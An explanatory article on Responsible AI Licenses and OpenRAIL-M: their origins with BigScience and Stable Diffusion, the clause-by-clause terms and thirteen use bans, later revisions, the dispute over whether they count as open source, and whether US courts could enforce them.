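# Responsible AI Licenses and OpenRAIL: use restrictions and open-source freedom

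## What an OpenRAIL license permits and forbids

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) is a license for an AI model, or for related code or data, that forbids listed uses and requires anyone who shares the material to pass on the same bans. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that otherwise lets people use, modify, share and sell the material without paying a fee. OpenRAILs became widely known in 2022, when the research project BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a version. Because of the bans, OpenRAIL licenses do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, though their drafters call them open.

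Copyright law gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it. A software license lets others do some or all of these things, usually on conditions. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little beyond keeping the copyright notice, so a company may build a closed commercial product on the code. Copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same license. Neither kind limits what people may use the program for.

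An AI model is partly code, but most of its value lies in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. BLOOM has 176 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning). The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, a chapter in an online handbook for researchers, argues that open source licenses don't account for how a model differs from source code, and so do little to promote its responsible use.

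### Origins

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first RAIL licenses to 2018. The RAIL Initiative, the volunteer group that promotes them, says it was founded in 2019. It began with two sample licenses, one for end users and one for source code, and its first list of forbidden applications included surveillance and crime prediction.

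Members of the group explained their reasoning in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which circulated as a preprint from 2020 and appeared at the FAccT conference two years later. They observed that companies and institutes had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody outside could enforce. Legislation was enforceable but slow. A developer who feared misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of GPT-2, but that also kept it from people with harmless purposes. Licensing seemed less extreme because it let developers publish a model while making good conduct a legal condition of using it.

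To show that this was practical, they turned existing documents into license clauses. From the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of AI principles, they derived a ban on imitating a person's voice or likeness to damage that person's reputation. From the fact sheet of an IBM weather model, which was trained on data from the northeastern United States and predicted poorly elsewhere, they derived a ban on forecasting for any other region. The impersonation clause addresses malicious use, while the weather clause addresses well-meaning people who trust a model beyond its competence. Much of the later argument about OpenRAIL concerns bans of the second kind. They also treated the license of the JSON data format as a warning. It requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil," but most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil, and such a general term gives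 a court little basis for deciding whether someone has violated it.

BigScience put the idea into practice on a large scale. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of AI models, led the project with support from French research institutions. BigScience's *RAIL License v1.0* (2022) is dated May 19, 2022, and BLOOM followed on July 12, according to Contractor's *Responsible AI licenses*. The project then made small changes to the text so that any developer could attach it to any model. The drafters removed the ties to BLOOM and added the words "information and/or content" to cover models that make pictures as well as text. This general version, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, is dated August 18, 2022. Four days later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a sister license, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under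 an open license* (2022) noted that the model could run on most recent consumer hardware.

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* laid out the naming scheme for these licenses. Letters after "RAIL" show which material the bans cover: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model and S for source code. A license whose bans cover both a model and its code would be a RAIL-MS. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets others relicense the material and its derivatives as they choose, provided they keep the bans. Meta's licenses for its models OPT-175B and SEER counted as RAILs without the prefix because they allowed only research use. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that the drafters devised the prefix after people kept asking whether BLOOM was open, so BLOOM's own license lacks it. Nobody enforces the scheme, and *New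 Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) mentions a license called AIPubs OpenRAIL that permits only research use.

### The terms, paragraph by paragraph

The general license has twelve numbered paragraphs and an appendix, Attachment A, which lists the forbidden uses. BigScience (2022) writes in the preamble that permissive open source licenses inspired the rights the license grants, and much of the text follows Apache 2.0.

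Paragraph 2 grants a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code. Paragraph 3 grants a similar license to the patents that contributors' work on the model would otherwise infringe, and ends it for anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent. Both grants are subject to the rest of the license, but the use restrictions apply only to the model and its derivatives, not to the code. The license allows commercial use. When Louis-P asked about this in the Hugging Face thread *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model*, a BigScience member replied that the license does not rule out commercial applications in general, though the restrictions must pass to any product built with the model.

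How far the conditions extend depends on the definitions in paragraph 1. Under 1e, a derivative is any modification of the model, any work based on it, or any other model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" so that the new model performs similarly. The two examples given are distillation, in which developers train a new, usually smaller model to imitate the original's answers or internal signals, and training on synthetic data, in which the new model learns from examples the original generated. Neither method requires copying any of the original's parameters, so a definition limited to altered copies would not cover the resulting models.

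Under 1g of OpenRAIL-M, distribution includes offering the model as a hosted service through a website or an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another). A company that sells only the model's answers is therefore a distributor, even if it keeps the weights to itself. The ordinary GPL has a well-known gap here, because a company that runs modified GPL software on its own servers gives nobody a copy and so doesn't have to share the source code.

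Paragraph 4 sets out a distributor's duties. The most important, in 4a, is to pass on the use restrictions, a requirement known as the flow-down. The distributor must include them "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs the model or a derivative, and must tell users that they apply. The distributor must also supply a copy of the license, mark changed files and keep the copyright notices. Otherwise, it may write its own terms, charge what it likes and keep its modified weights secret. The RAIL Initiative compares the flow-down to copyleft. The mechanisms are alike, but the GPL requires distributors to pass on the freedom to study and change the source code, whereas OpenRAIL-M requires them to pass on only the use restrictions.

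Paragraph 5 forbids anyone to use the model or a derivative for any purpose listed in Attachment A, and "use" includes running, fine-tuning and evaluating the model. It also obliges them to "require" their own users to comply. Mitchell, a lawyer, reads these two paragraphs in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) as creating a duty to make the bans enforceable but no clear duty to enforce them.

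Under paragraph 6, the licensor claims no rights in the model's outputs, "except as set forth herein," and the user is accountable for them. The same paragraph forbids any use of an output that violates the license, so the use restrictions still apply to a text or picture after the model has generated it.

Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise," and to update the model or alter its outputs. It also obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A lawyer's commentary on the website of the software company Sonar calls this in some ways the most radical clause in the license. Many businesses would dislike giving an outsider control over their running systems more than they dislike the ethical terms, and the clause doesn't specify what happens when an update blocks a function that the user has added. In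 practice, the licensor's power is limited. BigCode, a later project that revised the license, explains that a model has no built-in mechanism for restricting it, although a host that serves a model by API can revoke a user's access key. The licensor cannot use this method against someone who has downloaded the weights.

### The thirteen bans of Attachment A

The first ban, (a), covers any use that breaks an applicable law. The other twelve apply even if the act is legal where the user lives.

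Four of the restrictions concern harm to people. Users may not exploit or harm minors (b), spread verifiably false information in order to harm others (c), generate or spread personal information that could be used to harm someone (d), or defame, disparage or harass others (f). Two more concern deception about who or what is speaking. Users may not publish machine-generated content without a clear notice that a machine made it (e), or impersonate people without their consent, for example with deepfakes (g).

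Another three forbid discrimination and manipulation: discriminating against or harming people on the basis of their social behavior or their known or predicted personality (i), discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics (k), and exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to distort its members' behavior in a harmful way (j). The last three forbid using the model for sensitive decisions: fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations (h), medical advice and the interpretation of medical results (l), and information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum (m).

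The bans differ in what triggers them more than this grouping suggests. Ban (c) requires a purpose of harming others, so an honest mistake does not break it. Bans (i) and (k) also cover any use that "has the effect of" discriminating, so an employer could break them with a screening tool it believed to be fair. Ban (l) applies even without bad intent or a bad result, because using the model to read a laboratory report correctly still counts as interpreting medical results. Ban (m) gives predicting crime or fraud as its example, but its main clause, taken literally, would also cover a charity that uses the model to translate a refugee's statement for an asylum hearing.

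Broad wording has already drawn complaints from people with legitimate purposes. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread opened by BigScience member yjernite, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to ban (e). Steganography hides messages inside ordinary-looking text and could one day help people evade censorship, but a notice that a machine wrote the text would defeat its purpose. Companies also face borderline cases. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, a compliance guide from the Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, treats a student counseling chatbot as a borderline case of medical and psychological advice and calls for expert review. It also leaves the decision on a résumé-screening tool to the company's open source office, even where a human makes the final hiring choice.

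The drafters do not treat the list as complete or final. Licensors may choose restrictions that suit their own models, and a user who thinks a forbidden use is harmless can ask the licensor for separate permission. This works when the licensor is a company with one model and a legal department, but BigScience was a loose collaboration of researchers, and a small clinic might struggle to find anyone there with the authority to answer.

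### An example: blood tests by API

Suppose a company downloads a model licensed under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, fine-tunes it to answer questions about business documents, and sells access through an API. One customer, a clinic, pastes in patients' blood-test results and asks what they mean.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 allow the company to download and modify the model. Fine-tuning counts as use under paragraph 5, and answering questions about business documents is not on the list of forbidden uses. The fine-tuned model is a derivative under 1e, but the company does not have to give anyone a copy.

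A company that sells access to a model is distributing it under paragraph 1g, so paragraph 4 applies. The company must put the license's use restrictions into its terms of service (4a), notify its customers of them, and require customers to comply (5). Omitting the restrictions breaks the license even if no customer misuses the model.

The clinic breaks ban (l) when it asks about the blood tests. The ban binds the clinic through the company's terms of service, and may also bind it directly, because paragraph 1i defines "You" to include anyone making use of the model in an end-use application. Under paragraph 6, the clinic cannot avoid the ban by calling the answer mere output and filing it in the patient's record. Having a physician check every answer would not help either, since ban (l) makes no exception for supervision. If the company had advertised the service to clinics for this purpose,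 it would itself be breaking paragraph 5. Paragraph 7 gives the original licensor a right to restrict the clinic's use, but only the company can cut the clinic off, because the model runs on the company's servers.

Suppose a rival buys access to the same API, collects a million answers and trains a model on them from random weights, without ever having held the original weights. Under 1e, the rival's model is still a derivative because the rival used the outputs to make a model that performs similarly, and the rival's customers must accept the same thirteen bans. If the rival instead used the answers to train a detector of machine-written text, that part of the definition would not cover the detector, because it does not perform similarly to a chatbot. It is less clear whether a licensor could enforce any of this against the rival in court, especially if the rival had found the answers on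 the open web and had not agreed to any terms.

### How later versions changed the terms

The first revision, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), came within days. This license for the image generator Stable Diffusion keeps the numbered paragraphs but has eleven bans instead of thirteen. It omits (e), on undisclosed machine-generated content, and (g), on impersonation, which was the only ban that mentioned deepfakes. A fake picture that defames or harasses someone still violates another ban.

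The next change removed the duty to use the latest version. BigScience had meant it for emergencies in which a model turned out to have a dangerous fault and the developers released a repaired one. Users read it as an obligation to adopt every update at their own cost, even one that made the model worse. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning commentator, proposed a license without it, the OpenRAIL++-M. The text dated November 24, 2022, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, keeps the right to restrict misuse remotely and drops the rest of paragraph 7.

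BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made the most thorough revision for its code-writing model StarCoder. Its interim license, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, dropped the update duty and added a ban on generating malware. The final text also rewrote many of the older bans. *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* lists it as the latest RAIL as of May 4, 2023.

| Subject of the ban | BigScience, August 2022 | BigCode, May 2023 |
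|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Any that could be used to harm someone | Only with the purpose of harming others |
| Undisclosed machine-generated content | In any context | In any public context |
| Impersonation | Without the person's consent | For purposes of deception |
| Discrimination | By intent or by effect | By intent |
| Medicine | All medical advice and interpretation of results | Only as a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment |
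| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | All information generated for use there | Only fully automated decisions |

BigCode's wording would probably let the clinic use the model to interpret blood tests, as long as a physician treated the answer as a draft. An app that told patients they didn't need a doctor would still breach the license. The wording would also permit the charity's translations of asylum statements. The steganographer would benefit less, because a public post containing a hidden message would still need the notice.

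Other changes made the license stricter. In ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, the definition of a modified model no longer requires that the new model perform similarly to the old one, so the rival's detector would now count as one. "Harm" includes financial and reputational loss. The copyright grant is no longer irrevocable and is expressly conditional on compliance with the bans. Anyone who shares a modified model must also document it at least as well as the original. But distributors may replace Attachment A with similar restrictions that serve the same purpose, which suits companies whose standard contracts already contain such terms.

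The lists of bans diverged further with each revision. The commentary at Sonar raised the questions of whether each version of the list is a separate license and whether developers could combine models that carry different ones. Under the flow-down requirement, someone who merges two OpenRAIL models has to pass on the bans of both. The RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* describes a partial remedy: a web tool that assembles a license from ready-made restrictions and gives each license a unique identifier, so that software could one day check which bans apply to a given model.

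## Whether use restrictions are compatible with open source

Most programmers rely on the definitions of open source and free software maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the Free Software Foundation (FSF). The OSI approves licenses that meet the ten criteria of its Open Source Definition (OSD), and the FSF asks whether a license gives users four freedoms. Neither accepts a license that restricts what people may use a program for. Attachment A of an OpenRAIL license lists such restrictions, so the license is neither open source nor free software by these definitions. The RAIL Initiative says in its FAQ that OpenRAILs do not meet the OSI's definition.

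Much is still disputed. The licenses have "open" in their name, and their supporters doubt that rules written for software suit models. Years before BLOOM was released, some programmers wanted to abolish the rules against use restrictions.

### The rules and the reasons for them

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives a reason for each criterion. Criterion 5 forbids licenses to discriminate against any person or group, because open source benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute. Criterion 6 forbids them to restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor," such as business or genetic research. The OSI's stated reason, to prevent "license traps" that keep companies out, covers only the business example. The genetic research example extends the rule to ethical restrictions, since a developer who bars that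 use probably has an ethical objection rather than a commercial one.

In 2004, a participant on the OSI's mailing list suggested that the rule protected only particular industries. Scheifler (2004), in *OSD #6 (fields of endeavor) and research vs commercial rights*, pointed out that "business" is not an industry, so the rule must also protect kinds of use that cut across industries. This matters for OpenRAIL because many of its bans, such as those on harassment and impersonation, name no industry.

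The FSF's rule is simpler because any restriction on running a program makes it nonfree, so nobody has to work out what a "field" is. This rule is freedom 0, the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder, defends it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He stresses that freedom 0 only stops the license from adding limits of its own and exempts nobody from the law, so a person who commits fraud with a free program can still go to prison.

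### Four bans under the field-of-endeavor rule

Under the OSD, whether use restrictions are compatible with open source depends on what each one bans. The OSI approves or rejects a license as a whole, so one ban that breaks criterion 6 disqualifies the license.

The ban on medical advice is the plainest case, because medicine is a field of endeavor on any reading. BigCode's narrower version, which forbids only replacing a physician, is harder to classify because it restricts only one way of working in the field. Clark (2004), replying to Scheifler in the same thread, considered whether "restrict" might mean only "completely preclude" and thought this too narrow. In his view a license could require people to publish their changes or credit the authors, "but not much more," and BigCode's wording also fails that standard.

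The ban on use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum conflicts more clearly with criterion 6, which covers discrimination against fields of endeavor, than with criterion 5, which covers discrimination against persons or groups. The ban names specific fields and depends on the purpose of the use, so it applies to a charity or a law firm as much as to the police.

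The ban on undisclosed machine-generated text does not explicitly exclude any field. It requires a notice, as open source licenses often do, but their notices accompany copies of the program, while this one must accompany whatever people write with it. It is also impossible to comply in at least one field. For the steganography researcher who objected in yjernite's thread on the BLOOM license, having to label hidden messages amounts to a prohibition.

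Of the use restrictions, the ban on unlawful use is the most likely to be compatible with the OSD. In 2020 Grahame Grieve asked on the OSI's mailing list whether criterion 6 protected illegal activities. Moen (2020), in *Ethical open source licensing*, replied that he didn't think crime was a field of endeavor in the OSD's sense. If he is right, the ban doesn't violate criterion 6. But he also thought such a clause would achieve nothing, since licensors can't know the laws of every country and have no duty to enforce them.

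The OSI's note on criterion 5 suggests otherwise, since it allows a license to remind users of export laws but not to incorporate the restrictions itself. The FSF applies a similar rule. The GNU Project's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* classes the original license of Squeak, a programming system, as nonfree because it required users in every country to obey US export controls. OpenRAIL's ban on unlawful use is milder, since it refers only to laws that already apply to the user. But it still makes breaking those laws a breach of the license, even when the laws are unjust. A dissident who uses a model to get messages past a censor may be breaking the law at home, and would then also be violating the license.

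### Earlier ethical licenses

Programmers put use restrictions in software licenses long before anyone applied them to models. The best-known example is the JSON license, which requires that the software be used for good and not evil. The Hippocratic License, written by Coraline Ada Ehmke, is a more careful attempt. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* describes Ehmke as a leading figure in a movement for licenses that forbid unethical use. Version 2.1 of her license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1*, gives broad permission to use the software "if consistent with Human Rights Laws and Human Rights Principles." A court could at least look up what those laws require, but it could not look up what counts as "evil."

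More specific wording did not change how free software projects classified the licenses. *Licenses and compatibility*, published by Trisquel, a Linux distribution that accepts only free software, lists both the JSON license and version 1.1 of the Hippocratic License as nonfree and therefore incompatible with the GPL. Attachment A of the BigScience RAIL License is more specific still, but the German open source law institute ifrOSS also lists that license as nonfree. Precise drafting can make a ban less vague, but it can't satisfy those who object to any ban.

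Responsible AI Licenses are sometimes confused with an unrelated license that shares the acronym RAIL. In *Approval*, De Boni (2023) asked the OSI to approve a "Restricted Artificial Intelligence License," which would stop AI systems from using or copying ordinary software.

### The word "open"

The RAIL Initiative defends the name "OpenRAIL" by arguing that anyone may reuse, adapt, distribute and sell the material for any purpose the license does not prohibit. It adds that its main aim is not "to evangelize what is open and what is not."

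OpenRAIL isn't open under the Open Definition, a standard for data and other kinds of knowledge, even if a model is not software. Version 2.0 requires that everyone be free to use, change and share the material, subject only to conditions that preserve "provenance and openness." A ban on using a model for medical advice preserves neither, which weakens one possible defense of the name, that "open source" has a fixed meaning but "open" alone does not.

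Others have looked for a different name. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a webinar whose panelists included Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor, two of the people behind RAIL. One suggestion at the webinar was to leave the meaning of "open source" unchanged and call models with use restrictions "responsible source." Civil Software Licenses, a project whose licenses forbid building weapons, admits that these licenses probably fail the OSI's test and uses the term "civil open source."

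The programmer Noah Kantrowitz observed in *Why I Don't Support The OSI But Am Now A Member Anyway* (2019) that many large companies leave the vetting of licenses to the OSI and refuse any software that doesn't meet its definition of open source. An engineer at such a company may be unable to use an OpenRAIL model even for a purpose the license permits. The RAIL Initiative also warns that developers who build on an OpenRAIL model can't release their version under an open source license, because they must keep the use restrictions.

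### Whether models need different rules

The RAIL Initiative argues that existing open source licenses cover source code and compiled programs, and that applying them to models or data can be confusing. This is a reason to write new licenses, but not to restrict use, since a license could expressly cover weights and still allow any use. The Initiative also publishes OpenRAIL-S, which applies use restrictions to AI source code, so it can't justify the restrictions by the difference between models and code.

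Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue more broadly in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that policymakers have inherited a crude division between open and closed from software, where openness mainly meant access to source code. An AI system also depends on computing hardware, training data, weights and operating records, and its developer can open each of these to a different degree. These are mostly degrees of access, and someone could publish every part in full while still forbidding medical use, so the idea may help the case for OpenRAIL less than its supporters might hope.

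A better reason to treat models differently is that developers have much less control over what a large language model can do than over what a conventional program can do. In his essay, Stallman tells developers who worry about misuse that they can decide which features to write. That works for a text editor, but a language model learns to summarize contracts and interpret blood tests from the same mass of text. Safety training can make it refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning it further. A license may then be one of the few ways the developer can influence how people use the model.

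The OSI considered use restrictions while drafting its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and again decided not to allow them. Version 1.0, released in October 2024, requires that people be able to use an AI system for any purpose and without asking permission. Attachment A fails this condition as clearly as it fails the OSD. The OSI was more flexible about training data, which developers don't have to publish in full but must describe in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

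In April 2026, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager published a post declaring RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post at length. The conclusion follows partly from the FSF's definitions, since it regards any license that denies users a freedom as unethical. The post also objects that a company could obey every use restriction and still have power over its users, because RAIL licenses do not require anyone to supply the training inputs, training settings, trained model or source code that users would need to control their own computing.

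That describes OpenRAIL-M accurately, since a distributor's customers may receive all the bans but few of the freedoms the distributor had. But MIT and Apache 2.0 also let distributors pass on fewer freedoms than they received, and the FSF accepts both as free software licenses. The objection is an argument for copyleft over permissive licensing, and it would apply to OpenRAIL even if Attachment A contained no use restrictions.

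The FSF makes some allowance for developers who withhold training data for moral reasons, but not for those who restrict use for moral reasons. A post on the OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, quotes an earlier FSF statement that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The FSF would still call the resulting application nonfree, but thought that using it could be "ethically excusable."

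Slashdot commenters replied that the GPL is full of restrictions too, and that the FSF simply prefers its own. They are partly right, since every license that sets conditions reflects somebody's values. But someone who runs an ordinary GPL program at home and gives it to nobody has no duties under the GPL, while someone who runs an OpenRAIL model the same way must still obey all of Attachment A.

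### Whether the rules should change

Kantrowitz wants the OSI to retire criteria 5 and 6, partly for historical reasons. The OSD grew out of guidelines that Debian, a Linux distribution, used to decide which software it could package. A volunteer project that redistributes thousands of programs has good reason to avoid any that only some people may use. The OSI turned this packaging policy into a general test of what counts as open source. Kantrowitz gives the example of a license that bars military organizations. He admits that it would be very hard to draft, because its drafters would have to decide whether to bar contractors, law enforcement and civilian agencies that work with the military. He would still call software under such a license open source, because everyone permitted to use it would have all the usual freedoms.

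In *Open Source is Discrimination* (2021), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell calls the same criteria "glittering generalities" that companies cite against licenses they dislike for business reasons. His main concern is strong copyleft, which companies can portray as discrimination against makers of closed software. He shows that the criteria are easy to interpret too broadly, but a clause that forbids use for medical advice violates criterion 6 even on a narrow reading.

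Civil Software Licenses disputes the reasoning behind the OSI's definition of open source but does not ask the OSI to change it. The OSI writes in its FAQ that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." The project replies that a license should target evil actions rather than evil people, and that banning such actions takes nothing away from decent people, who would not want to commit them anyway.

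That reply depends on decent people agreeing about which actions are evil, and Stallman's main argument is that they don't. He supports medical experiments on animals, which the animal rights group PETA once proposed to forbid by license. He is not a pacifist, and has encouraged armies to adopt free software so they can check it for back doors. He would presumably reject the ban on weapons that Civil Software Licenses treats as common ground. OpenRAIL has the same difficulty, because although few people would defend exploiting children, many would defend using a model to explain a laboratory report to a patient who can't afford a doctor.

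Stallman also worries about restrictions accumulating. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and if each came with its author's own bans, users would have to check every license before starting a task. He expects most would switch to proprietary software. AI products raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that combines a speech recognizer, a language model and an image generator may face three different lists of restrictions. Standard bans would help, but OpenRAIL's drafters encourage licensors to choose restrictions that suit their own models.

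The remaining reply is that lawmakers should deal with harmful uses. Frederik Hvilshøj, who leads machine learning at the AI company Encord, argued in *Why we can't open-source a solution to A.I.'s ethical issues* (2023) that a license is unlikely to stop anyone willing to break human rights law. He would have governments test AI systems before release, much as they test medical products. Stallman similarly argues that a state that practices torture will ignore the license, and that its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit.

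These arguments work well against bans on what is already illegal. They are weaker against the rest of Attachment A, most of which also covers conduct that many countries allow. RAIL's supporters can point out that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. They include some forms of social scoring and of exploiting people's age or disability, which BigScience's license had restricted since 2022. EU law now largely covers what those two license terms restrict, but elsewhere a license may still be the only rule against such uses.

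This supports using licenses as a stopgap, which developers are free to do, but it is a weaker reason to change the OSD. *on evils in software licensing* complains that open source rules restrict an individual's "freedom to refuse," but the OSI cannot prevent anyone from publishing under a restrictive license. It can only withhold its approval. That approval is useful because it lets a company know, without reading the license, that no purpose is off limits. If the OSI retired criterion 6, every user would have to read the list of restrictions. The OSI has so far kept both criteria, and in 2024 one of its board members, Josh Berkus, gave a talk with the lawyer McCoy Smith called *Why FOSS Must Be Discrimination Free*.

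### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

In Europe, "open source" is also a legal category. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Article 53 waives this requirement for a model if its developer publishes the weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source license that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution." The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

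The Act does not refer to the OSI's definition, and Article 53 does not mention bans on particular uses. On a strict reading, "free and open-source" has its usual meaning among programmers, and a license that forbids medical advice does not fully allow "usage". On a looser reading, OpenRAIL-M grants all four permissions and attaches conditions to only one. A developer who wants the exemption would need to check each ban against the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, although only the EU's courts can interpret the Act with final authority.

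## Whether the use restrictions can be enforced

Suppose the clinic in the blood-test example knows about the ban on interpreting medical results and ignores it. To stop the clinic in a US court, the original licensor would have to own some right in the model and show that the clinic infringed that right or breached a contract. The licensor would also need a claim it could bring against this particular clinic, a ban clear enough for a judge to apply, and the money and evidence to bring a case.

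Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many licensors could enforce their use restrictions. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, studied chatbot terms and open-weight model licenses. Of the terms they studied, they concluded that those on open-weight models are the most likely to fail in court.

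### Copyright in weights

A software license can be enforced because a user who breaks it can lose permission to copy the program. If nobody holds a copyright in a model's weights, users need no permission to copy them, so the licensor can't enforce use restrictions by withdrawing that permission.

US copyright law protects only works with human authors. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register material a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the machine determines how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, because developers choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets the model's billions of weights. Developers can edit a few behaviors directly, but most of what a model does comes from automated training. In March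 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-authorship requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture rather than a model.

Weights may also be too functional for copyright. The Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that a compiled program is also a file of numbers that instructs a computer, and US courts have treated copying one as infringement since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler only translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form.

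A developer could claim copyright in other parts of the package. A collection of texts can be protected if someone selected them creatively, but most developers gather training data from the web with automatic filters and don't own the texts. A developer could also argue that the model stores copies of documents the developer wrote, but few would want to, because authors and publishers who sue AI companies make the same argument about their own works. The code that runs a model is probably protected, but users can usually run the weights with other software, and OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions don't apply to the code.

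### Infringement, contract and preemption

Even a licensor with a copyright could not treat every forbidden use as infringement. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy and can make a violation infringement, and covenants, which are separate promises enforceable only under contract law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open source license can be conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another held that violating a license term infringes copyright only if the violation is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. It therefore treated a game company's ban on cheating software as a covenant.

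A duty to keep copyright notices on redistributed copies is connected to the licensor's copyright, but a ban on harassing people has a weak connection to it at best. BigCode's conditional copyright grant helps the licensor's argument but may not be enough to establish that connection.

A licensor can bring a contract claim without holding a copyright, but only against a user who agreed to the terms. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, and the official download pages for Meta's Llama models and Stability AI's image generators now require that click. Courts are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website.

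A valid contract can still be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act bars state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. To decide whether a claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

Courts disagree about what counts as the extra element that saves a contract claim from preemption by copyright law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago treated the agreement itself as the extra element, so under its approach copyright almost never preempts a contract. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions.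 Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected the claim because it amounted to control over copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

Federal copyright law can preempt contract claims even over material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to gain control that Congress had denied it. A licensor who fails to establish copyright in the weights therefore can't count on contract law to enforce the use restrictions.

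Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition the most vulnerable restrictions. Many AI companies forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs, and like Genius, they are trying to control the reuse of material they probably don't own. Responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable because they concern the purpose and effects of a use more than the copying. A ban on impersonation protects people's privacy and likeness, and a ban on unauthorized professional advice protects public safety. In one hypothetical case, OpenAI sues the organizers of a disinformation campaign who pasted ChatGPT's answers into social media. The organizers did copy text, but OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the resulting damage to the company.

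Responsible-use terms could still fail under a broader form of preemption, which bars state-law claims that obstruct the purposes of federal copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup used this test to reject X's attempt to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. He wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system" through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users. He accepted that laws with other aims, such as protecting privacy, should survive. Henderson and Lemley would extend that exception to bans on harmful use, unless a company is using them to disguise commercial restrictions.

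OpenRAIL-M's definition of a derivative is more open to challenge than most of the use restrictions in Attachment A, because it extends the license to models trained on another model's outputs. A rival that collects a million answers from a company's API could argue, as Google did against Genius, that the licensor is trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own.

### Who can sue whom

Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This matters more for downloadable models than for chatbots, because the weights pass from one person to another. People regularly upload copies with the license altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original license.

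The lawyer Kate Downing raised the problem of the licensor's lack of a contract with later users in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023). The flow-down in OpenRAIL-M is meant to solve this by giving the company in the blood-test example a contract with the clinic. The company can then sue the clinic but may not want to sue a paying customer, while the licensor, which may want to act, probably has a contract only with the company. If the company left the bans out of its terms, the licensor could complain about the omission, but the clinic would not have broken any promise.

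The company may also have no duty to enforce the bans it passes on. It must "require" users to comply, which could mean confronting violators, threatening to sue them or suing them, and Mitchell could argue for or against such a duty. He adds that the license doesn't specify who may enforce the bans. He would also have the license say that users "agree to" comply, because lawyers reliably associate "agree" with a contract.

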